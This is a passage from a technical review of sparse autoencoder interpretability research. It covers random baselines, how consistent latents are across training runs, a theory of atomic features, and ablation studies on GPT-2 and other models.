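All fifteen SAEs outperformed the random control, but thirteen did worse than a simple subtraction of averages. Three SAEs with identical settings recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, so a study with a single SAE could have reached a very different estimate by chance. Reconstruction quality did not predict steering performance. The SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovered 53.5%, while the best SAE for steering had nearly three times as much unexplained variance.

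A learned unit may beat random directions only because the input contains an easy pattern, such as a single word. A latent can track such a pattern even in an untrained transformer.

### Whether another SAE finds the same latents

If a latent corresponds to a feature of the network, an SAE trained from a different random initialization should usually learn it too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report this agreement between training runs as routinely as they report reconstruction.

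Agreement between SAEs also needs a random baseline. A common measure takes each decoder column in one SAE, finds its highest cosine similarity with any column in the other, and averages the results. Two random dictionaries score above zero, because the closest of many random directions is always somewhat similar. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* applied this measure to a small transformer with d = 128 that had learned modular arithmetic. Agreement eventually reached 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random score, so the random score was about 0.30. For an SAE with 73,728 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the random score would be 0.09. An agreement of 0.30 would therefore be at chance level in the small transformer but far above it in Gemma.

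Liu found that reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a similar delay. With limited compute, reconstruction seemed to have converged while agreement was still within 1.5% of the random score. Longer training made the columns more alike, but agreement in when latents fired and in their effects lagged behind. So an SAE can easily beat a random dictionary on reconstruction while its directions are about as reproducible as random ones.

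Good probing scores do not guarantee reproducible latents either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet probing accuracy with the single best latent was about as high at 5 million tokens as at 500 million. These two SAEs had largely different latents but did about equally well, so a win by either could not show that its particular latents were the network's own units.

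*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often individual latents reappear across 96 SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 layer, differing only in their random start. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a column whose cosine with the latent's own column was at least 0.7. For a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is about 19 standard deviations from zero. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

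The unstable latents occupied roughly the same region in every run, and that region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents occupied, so the unstable latents were not simply noise. If a group of activations fills a plane evenly, an SAE can rebuild them with three directions 120 degrees apart, and a second SAE can do equally well with those directions rotated by 60 degrees. The closest pairs then have a cosine of only 0.5, so no latent reappears even though both SAEs found the same plane. In an artificial test, the researchers placed 20 features in a plane and 80 in general positions. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

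Stability also distinguished trained from untrained networks. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents' descriptions could still score highly. Stability is therefore a useful second test when auto-interpretability gives a tie. Stability alone does not prove learning, because a strong pattern in the text could also lead every SAE to the same latent.

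### Shared features across dictionary sizes

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proposed a more optimistic account. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from one fixed set. Under conditions on the data and on the features' directions, they prove that an SAE with m latents recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs in which feature i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger m makes T(m) smaller, so larger SAEs should keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

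Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, again with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of five larger SAEs. When they trained SAEs on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, so similar data alone would not explain the overlap. Untrained copies of the same models would be a useful control, since common words and topics could produce shared latents even if the models had learned nothing.

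This seems to conflict with earlier evidence that SAEs are unstable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama-3-8B. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or about 2% of the largest dictionary's 131,072 latents, so most latents in that dictionary could be unstable without contradicting the result. The theory also guarantees recovery only for common features, and in GPT-2 the unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%.

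A deeper disagreement concerns latents that share a small subspace. The theorem requires any small group of feature directions to be clearly independent, which three directions in a plane cannot be. The theory therefore excludes by assumption the situation that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* offers as an explanation for instability. Ghosh and colleagues need a similar condition to prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data learn the same latents. If part of a network's activity has no unique set of directions, larger dictionaries and more data will not make SAEs converge on the same one.

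### Whether the network depends on the unit

A win at probing does not show that the network uses a latent. Chanin's SAE with the shuffled decoder easily beat the random one on sparse probing, but its causal edits failed.

Ablation is a more direct test, but two studies of GPT-2 seem to disagree about which latents matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, removing stable latents harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that compensates for the lower activity of unstable latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how much damage removing each one alone causes, and finds that on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

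The dominant direction in the activations explains most of the top 50 latents. An SAE can rebuild this direction from latents that point only partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. Let the dominant direction be the first coordinate, and suppose two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) each fire with strength 10. They sum to the correct value, (10, 0). Removing one leaves (5, −8.7), which has a large error in a direction where the activation had no component. The damage comes from breaking the cancellation, and another SAE can build the same sum from different pairs. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

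Such latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so random samples of stable and unstable latents can give very different results from a list of the top 50. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation (0.11 to 0.19). The studies also used different dictionary sizes and amounts of data, so selection may not fully explain the disagreement.

In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Without this correction, a latent can beat random units, cause great damage when removed, and still be only one of many ways for an SAE to rebuild the same activation.
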